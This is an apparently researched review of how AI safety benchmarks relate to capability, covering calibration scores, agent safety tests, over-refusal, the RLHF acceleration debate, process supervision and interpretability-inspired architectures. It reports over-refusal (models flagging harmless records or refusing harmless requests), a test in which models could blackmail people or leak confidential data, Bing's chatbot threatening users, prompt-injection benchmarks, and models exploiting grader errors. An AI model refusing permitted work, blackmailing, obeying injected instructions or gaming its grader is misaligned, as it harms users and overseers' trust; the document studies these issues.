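The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, because its refinement term shrinks as a model gets more answers confidently right. This term can outweigh the calibration term, so a more accurate model can get a better score even if it is worse calibrated.

| | How often right | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
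|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Model Y | 80% | 95% | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1825 | 0.15 |

Lower is better for both the Brier score and RMS calibration error. X is perfectly calibrated and Y is overconfident by 15 percentage points, yet Y has the better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. Y would keep that lead however overconfident it was, since even with 100% confidence in every answer its Brier score would be only 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. RMS calibration error leaves out the refinement term, so it ranks X first.

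This is what Ren and colleagues found with real models. They compared each measure with the models' accuracy on the same questions, not with the general capability score. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5% among chat models, and RMS calibration error at 20.1%. For image models on ImageNet, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. (They reversed both measures first, so that a positive correlation means more accurate models do better.)

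RMS calibration error is clearly the better choice for comparing models, but the 20.1% correlation is the most favourable of three results. Among chat models, the correlation was 38.6% on MedQA, a test based on medical exams, and 47.9% on PIQA, a test of everyday physics. The PIQA value is above the 40% line. Ren and colleagues also tried temperature tuning, which adjusts a single number to make a model more or less confident in all its answers. This lowered the correlation to 31.0% on MedQA and −7.0% on PIQA. Part of the original correlation probably arose because weaker models tend to be too confident or not confident enough, which is easy to correct.

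Chat models had an RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models. Further training had made the models more useful in conversation, but their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. A comparison of Brier scores could easily have hidden this decline in calibration.

### Agents and the "always unsafe" answer

Ren and colleagues mostly tested models that answer questions, but many current models work as agents, using tools and carrying out several steps by themselves. Wang, Han and colleagues audited four benchmarks for agents in July 2026 (*Safety, or Just Capability?*), using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

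R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what an agent did. In the other three benchmarks, the model acts as the agent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in the material its tools return, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

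The version of R-Judge that Wang and colleagues used has 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe and 270 harmless. Its official score is F1, which combines precision (the share of records labelled unsafe that really are) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 0.527, because 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, and its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results had a lower F1, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

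The score also hides large differences between real models. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records and got an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, recognised only 4% of them, but Wang and colleagues' other figures imply that it caught nearly all the unsafe records, which gives an F1 of about 0.70. A developer choosing by F1 would see no difference between a model that separates safe from unsafe records fairly well and one that flags almost every record as unsafe.

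Wang and colleagues also calculated two alternatives to recall. Specificity is the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and recall, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. They then correlated recall and both alternatives with accuracy on MMLU and on GPQA across 20 models.

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
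|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Each row uses the same models and answers, so whether R-Judge "tracks capability" depends on which summary of those answers one chooses. A program that always answered "harmless" would get a perfect specificity score, so specificity isn't simply the purer safety measure. Specificity also had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU among the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, which fell to 0.16 as they added more.

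Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues compared two of the safety benchmarks. Among seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety correlated at −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless behaviour were also more willing to carry out harmful tasks. Among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the result for 18 models is not very stable, because leaving out a single developer can move it anywhere from −0.22 to 0.39.

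The benchmarks rank models quite differently. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge specificity. One possible reason is that AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a model that tries but isn't capable enough to succeed counts as safe.

InjecAgent has a related problem. Some models often produced output that the scoring program could not use, and less capable models tended to do so more. Llama 3.1 8B gave usable output on 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack in 31.9% of those. Its score across all 300 items would be 12.3% if every unusable output counted as a failure to resist, and 73.7% if every one counted as resistance.

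### Tests with the same label

In a broader study published in September 2026, Desai and colleagues collected 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety, and grouped them by what their creators said they measured, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They dropped four benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together, and another four because scores depended too much on whether models used the expected answer format. They then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models in a similar order.

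Different capability tests ranked models similarly. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with one another, which fits a single general capability. Safety tests agreed much less. Pairs of tests that shared a label, such as refusal, bias or safety detection (recognising unsafe content), often had correlations near or below zero. A company that reports progress on one refusal test may therefore show none on another.

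Desai and colleagues found that scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed better than scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average. The way a test works therefore seems to matter more than it should. The researchers don't infer that the safety tests are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

Answer format also affects how closely a safety test correlates with other tests. SG-Bench has a refusal test in which models choose between two options. It correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning tests, one of them taken from the American law school admission test, and its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of refusal tests with written replies. Format may therefore explain part of the contrast between high and low correlations in the 2024 study, where most of the high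 ones come from tests with fixed answers and the jailbreak tests use written replies. It can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench uses written replies and correlates strongly with capability, while scores on the multiple-choice sycophancy test get worse as capability rises.

BBQ, a test of social bias, is a good example of a misleading label. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reads carelessly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

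They averaged BBQ's ambiguous questions with the questions whose text gives the answer. Ren and colleagues had scored the two types separately and found that, among chat models, the correlation with capability was −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the unambiguous ones. The resemblance to reasoning may therefore come mainly from the unambiguous half. This is still a problem because developers often report BBQ accuracy. According to Desai and colleagues, it was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. A better bias score in a new model may reflect less prejudice or only better reading comprehension.

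A model can also look safe by refusing too much. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42 between tests of refusal and tests of avoiding excessive refusal. R-Judge's F1 score has the same weakness. The weakness has little to do with capability, so a benchmark can be independent of general capability and still reward unwanted behavior.

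Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They examined the benchmarks' design and did not measure correlations with capability. Only 38% of the benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, outside regulation or social standard, which may be one reason tests with the same label disagree. Most of the benchmarks (81%) covered only known risks that their designers had specified in advance. A similar share (79%) used a pass rate or equivalent as their main or only result, and only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harms.

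Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate by how common the relevant requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of the test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, such requests made up about 0.05% and 5.93% of the total. This gives roughly one unrefused request in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (Yu and colleagues report about one in 830 for sexual content, but this does not follow from their inputs.) The estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 800, even though the refusal rates look fairly similar. Differences in severity could easily reverse which category takes priority. Neither a pass rate nor its correlation with capability measures how much harm a better score would prevent.

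### How the 2024 findings have held up

The finding that tests of moral knowledge track capability has held up well. Desai and colleagues checked it by predicting whether each model would answer each question correctly, first from a single ability estimate per model and then from a separate estimate for each of two benchmarks. They measured prediction quality by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate estimates should predict noticeably better. Separate estimates improved AUC by only 0.012 when one benchmark tested ethics and the other capability, the same as for pairs of capability benchmarks. The improvement was 0.062 when one tested refusal and the other excessive refusal.

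They also found that the group containing WMDP and the sycophancy test had a strong negative correlation with capability, as in 2024. They had classified TruthfulQA as a knowledge benchmark from the start, following an earlier large evaluation project. Their results were mostly the same for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so old, weak models don't explain the results.

But the new results don't show that safety benchmarks in general are capability benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated with capability tests only 0.04 more strongly, on average, than with other kinds of safety tests. This is partly because safety tests rank models so differently that there is no common safety ranking to compare with.

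The results for jailbreaks and harmful behaviour may have changed with newer models. The closest thing to a rerun on 2026 models comes from Wang and colleagues. According to their own records, they added about 20 models to two of their tests in July 2026, using MMLU and GPQA to measure capability. One test puts the model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone or leak confidential information. Avoiding such behaviour correlated with capability at −0.44 among the original 21 models and at −0.16 among the expanded set of 40. In the other test, the correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability rose from 0.08 to 0.34.

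In both cases the more capable models look relatively safer than before, but the uncertainty is large enough that both correlations may be unchanged. Wang and colleagues also used different prompts and a different measure of capability from the 2024 jailbreak tests, so their study is not a repeat of those tests. If the link between capability and jailbreak resistance has become positive, the most likely reason is that the developers of the strongest models also put more work into defences. A benchmark that was once of little use for safetywashing could then become useful for it.

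Differences between developers were larger than either shift. On the blackmail and leaking test, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability scores but safety scores of 0.99 and 0.19. On the jailbreak test, scores ranged from 0.09 for Mistral Large to 0.98 or 0.99 for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These results support the 2024 finding that general capability does not determine how a model behaves when asked to do harm. Wang and colleagues also found that AgentHarm and their jailbreak test agreed at 0.72 after they adjusted for capability. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the agreement is good evidence that such compliance is a real property separate from capability, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of safety.

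Neither team tested calibration, so the contrast between the Brier score and RMS calibration error still rests on the models of 2024. The mathematical reason for the contrast applies to any model, but RMS calibration error may track accuracy more or less closely now than in 2024. The teams also left out MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, so the high correlation between human preferences and capability comes from the older chat models too. There is reason to expect that correlation to persist, though, because developers train models directly on what people prefer.

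## Human feedback and scalable oversight as routes to more capable models

RLHF has drawn more debate over its effect on AI capabilities than any other method from safety research. Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what their developers or users intend, turned it into a practical method. It then helped make ChatGPT one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history.

### How RLHF works

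After pretraining, a language model continues text the way a web page might, which often isn't what the user wants. In an example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), someone asks OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responds with three more requests for stories.

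Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to produce InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate good responses written by about 40 contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. This first step didn't involve reinforcement learning.

Next, the contractors compared responses. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the model wrote several responses and a contractor ranked them. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each response a number r such that the differences between numbers predict people's choices:

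P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If response A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the contractor's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the contractor picks A and 1.31 if the contractor picks B, so surprising choices change the reward model more.

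In the last step, the language model responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates.

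This procedure does not separate safety from usefulness. Contractors may mark a response down because it is insulting, is wrong or ignores half the request, and the reward model combines these judgments into one number. This is probably why human preference scores correlate so strongly with general capability.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The modern method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, which applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how anyone would write a good scoring rule.

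The paper's introduction gives two motives. One is the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from people's values. The other is to make reinforcement learning useful for far more things by extending it beyond tasks with a clear scoring rule, where it had mainly succeeded.

Christiano wanted to move on to language models quickly because he thought they were the most important setting for studying alignment. An early prototype in 2017 wasn't promising enough to scale up. A team under Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and later work applied the method to summaries.

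On prompts from OpenAI's customers, evaluators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, released in early 2022, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. The last training step for that larger InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. That finding could have given even a company interested only in profit a reason to invest in alignment.

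ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) described its training as the InstructGPT method with slightly different data, including conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early that year. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that ChatGPT and the models OpenAI already sold to developers were "fundamentally the same technology", with perhaps a small difference due to RLHF. But the public reacted very differently to ChatGPT. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

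### Ability and usability

A gain in ability lets a model do something it couldn't do before, even with careful prompting and many attempts, while a gain in usability makes it easier for people to get the model to do what it already could. Some tests in the InstructGPT experiments help separate the two.

InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 of the same size fell from 85% to 71% when GPT-3 was given a better prompt with examples of instructions being followed. A skilled user could therefore get some of InstructGPT's advantage from GPT-3 through prompting alone. GPT-3 could also answer questions about code, but it needed more careful prompting. On one such question, it gave an answer about half the time and otherwise produced something else, such as a list of multiple-choice options.

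On ordinary benchmarks, RLHF made GPT-3 worse at reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation from French to English, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining data into the last stage of training. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, but still did worse on translation and two reading tests.

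A test of general capability before and after RLHF in 2022 would have shown a capability externality close to zero, or even negative, so by that measure RLHF looks like good safety work. But RLHF also made the models much more attractive products, and a benchmark of school science questions can't measure the investment that such products bring in.

The distinction between ability and usability gets weaker when a model has to carry out long tasks by itself. If a model does each step of a ten-step task correctly 90% of the time, it will finish the whole task about 35% of the time. If further training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. The model could already do each step, but for anyone who wants the whole task done, the training has made it more capable.

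### Christiano's defence

In 2023, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He argued that capability gains from safety research are usually a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. He also thought RLHF wasn't very important commercially at that point. In his view, imitating good responses worked nearly as well, and other people would have developed RLHF anyway by the time it mattered more.

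His positive case was that harder alignment work needs RLHF first. Like RLHF, several proposals for supervising very capable AI, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, train a model on scarce and expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought this was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong once it worked. Building RLHF, the simple version, let people study its failures in real systems.

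He also doubted that holding back RLHF would gain much time, because people would underestimate AI for longer, then suddenly notice their mistake and invest faster. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters oppose new ones.

Christiano estimated how much his work had accelerated AI, though he called the numbers wild guesses. He thought he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. The estimates cover all his work at OpenAI in that period, including early language model training, not just RLHF.

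Christiano conceded a point that weakens the defence. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else and let others develop RLHF once it became commercially useful. Christiano considered this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact.

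### Habryka's $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that ChatGPT had just shown how valuable RLHF was. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of that effect to RLHF, which he took to be the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

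Christiano replied that this got the cause wrong. The underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation. He thought ChatGPT was a sensation because language models had become much better than the public realised, and that people would have found out soon anyway, when GPT-4 was released at the latest. He also thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

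Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka thought money drawn in by ChatGPT was three to five times as harmful as other AI spending, because more of it would go directly to building general AI.

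| Estimate by | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

The gap between the last two rows is much smaller than the tone of the argument suggests. Neither Habryka nor Christiano derived his figures from a detailed model, so a difference of about a factor of four is well within the expected error. They disagree more about how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF. Habryka said at least half, which would be at least four to eight weeks on his figures. Christiano thought most of the effect would have happened without RLHF.

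Habryka also worried that more large companies would join the race and make regulation harder, an effect that a number of weeks doesn't measure. Another commenter thought that Google and Microsoft might welcome regulation because they could afford the costs more easily than smaller competitors.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this depends on how good a chatbot OpenAI could have made without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The InstructGPT results give a partial answer, since evaluators preferred the full model about 73% of the time to a baseline trained only to imitate. That is a real advantage, but a chatbot without RLHF would still have won about a quarter of the comparisons.

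OpenAI also sold two models that differed in whether they were trained with RLHF. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, text-davinci-002 was trained on human demonstrations and highly rated model responses, while text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a modest difference between them. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either.

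A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about its worst responses, so average quality may be the wrong thing to compare. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in early 2023. Another commenter guessed that it had been trained without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that imitation alone gave an unviable product. Others thought that Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. One chatbot whose training was secret is weak evidence, but the general point about worst responses seems right, and it supports Habryka's view.

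The other big unknown is how soon someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano and colleagues cite ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, published between 2011 and 2016, and say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues. Their contribution was to make it work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. Since the idea was already in print, someone would very likely have applied it to language models eventually.

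"Eventually" could still mean years. Habryka noted that, apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, no capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system by the time of ChatGPT. DeepMind is a partial counterexample, since it published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But Irving, one of Sparrow's authors, had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI, so Sparrow doesn't show that an independent group would have built such a system as quickly.

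Habryka also complained that some people defended RLHF research both as valuable work that might not otherwise happen and as harmless work that others would have done anyway. Christiano answered that most research has its effect by making things happen sooner, and that this is true of the benefits as well as the costs. His answer is consistent, but it means he can't use the inevitability of RLHF to dismiss the costs while counting the benefits in full.

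### Nielsen's criticism

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He thinks AI would still have been a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things. He compares alignment to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, which help make a nuclear arsenal possible because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. Nielsen admires Christiano's essay but thinks it only partially addressed how much RLHF would hasten dangerous systems.

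The comparison with Tay probably exaggerates the effect of RLHF. Without RLHF, OpenAI could still have released a model trained on good demonstrations, and it would have behaved far better than Tay. The bomb analogy is better because it doesn't depend on RLHF in particular. Customers, investors and governments won't accept a powerful system that nobody can direct, so any method that makes AI easier to direct will also make it easier to sell.

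In 2023, Nielsen was torn about practical alignment work and didn't conclude that people should stop doing it. He thought it might be the only way to learn how to build safe systems, but that it might also speed up a bad outcome while hardly making a good one more likely.

Two years later, *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) was more critical, describing alignment as largely "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies pay for because their customers want it. Nielsen argues that the main danger is the power that very capable AI will give to whoever uses it, including people who remove its safeguards or never add any. Markets pay for polite chatbots but much less for defences against cheap new weapons, so he would rather see people work on governance and defence outside the AI companies.

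But if companies would pay for alignment work anyway, one more researcher who volunteers for it makes little difference to how fast AI advances. This supports Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF without him. It also supports Nielsen's advice, because that researcher would make little difference to safety either.

### Grading each step

RLHF works only if people can tell good responses from bad ones. Scalable oversight is meant to help when they can't, for instance because a proof is too long to check. One approach is process supervision, which grades each step of a model's reasoning, whereas outcome supervision grades only the final answer. People who can't judge a whole argument may still be able to check each step.

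The best-known study is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and people marked each step as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. A grading model then learned to predict the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. For example, a solution with three steps at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98 scores 0.84, but it would score 0.19 if the middle step were at 0.20.

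For comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained an outcome grader only on whether solutions reached the right answer. In the main test, GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each grader picked one solution per problem. The step grader's choice was right on 78.2% of the problems, clearly better than the outcome grader's. On 234 questions from exams too recent to have been in GPT-4's pretraining data, with 100 solutions each, the step grader scored 72.9%, the outcome grader 63.8%, and taking the most common answer 61.3%.

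The two large graders had learned from different sets of solutions, which made the comparison a little unfair. A smaller experiment trained graders on identical solutions, and the step grader still did better at every dataset size. An earlier DeepMind study had found no difference in final-answer accuracy on easier school problems. Lightman and colleagues think that study used too few step labels for the advantage to appear, and their own results with small datasets are consistent with that.

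OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics. The safer method also performed better, so companies would have a reason to adopt it. For someone who wants to keep capability externalities close to zero, that performance gain is a problem.

However, the experiment measured only performance in mathematics. The argument that process supervision is safer is that it rewards reasoning people have approved, which reduces the incentive to reach the right answer through bad reasoning. This is plausible, but solving more problems correctly isn't evidence for it.

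Lightman and colleagues kept GPT-4 fixed and improved only the choice among its solutions, so the model itself did not become better at mathematics. If a model solves a problem on 3% of attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right, and a good grader can find it. In that sense, the grader made existing ability usable. But a laboratory could also use the same grader to reward the model during training, which Lightman and colleagues called a natural next step.

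### Model-written critiques

A critic model describes what is wrong with a piece of work instead of giving each step a number. Critic models were originally meant to help human supervisors notice mistakes. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code, and it caught more of them than paid human reviewers did. This helps supervision first, but a model that receives a correct bug report can usually fix the bug, so better critics should also lead to better code.

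In mathematics, critics may be more reliable than step graders on difficult problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a comparison in which existing step graders performed poorly on problems harder than those in two standard benchmarks, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. Models can also be trained directly on data about critiques. Lightman and colleagues further trained their large models on mathematical text, including about 500 million tokens of data from grading critiques. This training improved mathematical reasoning overall, but they didn't report how much the critique data contributed.

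Step graders can also guide revision. In a method from *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026), a grader finds the weakest step in a solution, and the model rewrites everything from that point. The procedure would be equally useful to a human supervisor checking for errors and a developer trying to raise scores.

### Where today's reasoning models came from

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, account for most of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming. The published evidence is incomplete, but it suggests that these models mostly did not come from process supervision. If they had, they would be one of the largest capability externalities of any safety research.

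OpenAI released its 800,000 human labels of reasoning steps to encourage alignment research, and others used them to build models that reason better. *OpenR* (2024), an open project to reproduce advanced reasoning, trained its step grader partly on them. But human labels are expensive, and researchers soon found a substitute, described in *MM-PRM* (2025), in which a model continues a partial solution several times. The share of attempts that reach the right answer becomes the grade for the last step of the partial solution. If six out of eight succeed, the grade is 0.75. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) belongs to the same line of work, and the goal stated in its title is better mathematical reasoning.

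This substitute still raises scores, but it gives up most of what made process supervision attractive for safety. People no longer approve the reasoning, and the grades depend on knowing the final answer, so the method doesn't help with tasks whose results nobody can check.

Even automated step grading doesn't seem to be the main way of training reasoning models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, write that most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only the final result, and that step graders' scores are often noisy. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on these scores can learn to exploit the grader's errors without reasoning any better. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, ran into this problem with R1, an influential reasoning model released in January 2025. Its researchers tried step graders, found they weren't worth the trouble, and mainly rewarded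 correct answers and code that passed tests.

Rewarding correct answers is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the 2017 paper on human preferences used standard algorithms for its reinforcement learning. R1 therefore drew little on process supervision, though DeepSeek did use RLHF in a later stage, training R1 with models of human preferences to make it more helpful and less harmful.

Lightman and some of his co-authors went on to work on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so process supervision may have contributed ideas, tools or experience. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to show how much. DeepSeek got similar results within months by rewarding final answers, so process supervision was probably not essential, though DeepSeek already knew from o1 that long reasoning was worth pursuing.

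## Interpretability research and capability evaluations

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of computation. Researchers try to work out what the activations represent and what each part of the network does. Many hope this will let people catch a deceptive model even when its answers look fine, but understanding how a model works may also help people build a better one.

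In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) describe several ways interpretability research could advance AI capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might directly make it more capable, though they knew of no such case. A finding might give someone else the idea for a new design. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary development, because a developer who can see whether a model has learned a concept doesn't have to guess from its answers.

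### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos", is the best-known example of a finding inspiring a new design. It was meant to replace most of the attention in transformers, the standard architecture for language models. When a transformer processes a token, attention compares it with every earlier token and copies information from the ones that match. This works well, but doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

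State space models are cheaper on long texts because they carry forward a summary of fixed size, called the state, and update it at every step:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at step i, xᵢ is the state, yᵢ is the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices learned in training. In 2022 these models did well on audio but worse than transformers on language.

That year, researchers at Anthropic published a study of induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will follow again. If a document has mentioned "Marie Curie", an induction head makes "Curie" more likely after the next "Marie". The researchers argued that this ability accounts for most in-context learning, which is how models pick up patterns from their prompts.

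In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this idea to find out what state space models lacked. They trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a" again, and must answer "2".

| Accuracy | Guessing | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
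|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5.0% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25.0% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state space models. Fu and colleagues concluded that such models were bad at remembering what came after a particular token and at comparing tokens that are far apart. They designed the H3 layer to do both:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

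Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and the two SSMs are state space models. In the part of the layer that handles the key "a", the shift model delays its input, so when "2" arrives, its output still indicates that the previous token was "a". Multiplying that output by V passes the "2" on, whereas after any other key the product would be zero. The diagonal model stores the "2", and when "a" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves it.

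Fu and colleagues borrowed a diagnostic test and a reason to think it mattered. They took the multiplication from a different source, linear attention, an older substitute for ordinary attention that needs less computation. They cite a 2016 paper on neural network memory as the source of the associative recall task.

### What H3 gained

Fu and colleagues compared models of about 125 million parameters by their perplexity on web text, where lower is better.

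| Model | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer scored 20.6, so H3 alone closed most of the gap. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer, but so did a hybrid with Gated State Spaces, which alone had hardly done better than guessing on the induction head task. Adding two attention layers cut H3's lead over Gated State Spaces from 3.0 points to 0.2, presumably because the attention layers could do the recalling themselves. The insight from interpretability therefore made very little difference to the hybrids, though it mattered a lot for models without attention.

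H3 hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters also had lower perplexity than comparable transformers. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,240 tokens per second after long prompts, compared with 520 for a transformer of that size. This speed comes from the fixed-size state, which other state space models share.

### Whether later models used it

H3's clearest descendant is *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), whose basic block merges H3's block with another standard component. Gu and Dao reused the induction head task as a test. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the task perfectly on sequences of over a million tokens. Dao had been one of two lead authors on the H3 paper.

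However, Gu and Dao found H3's mechanism insufficient for selective copying, a task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A plain state space model scored 18.3%, and H3's multiplications raised this to 57.0%. Mamba's main innovation was to let the state space model's parameters depend on the current input, so that it can retain some tokens and ignore others. With that change alone, and without H3's multiplications, the model scored 97.0%.

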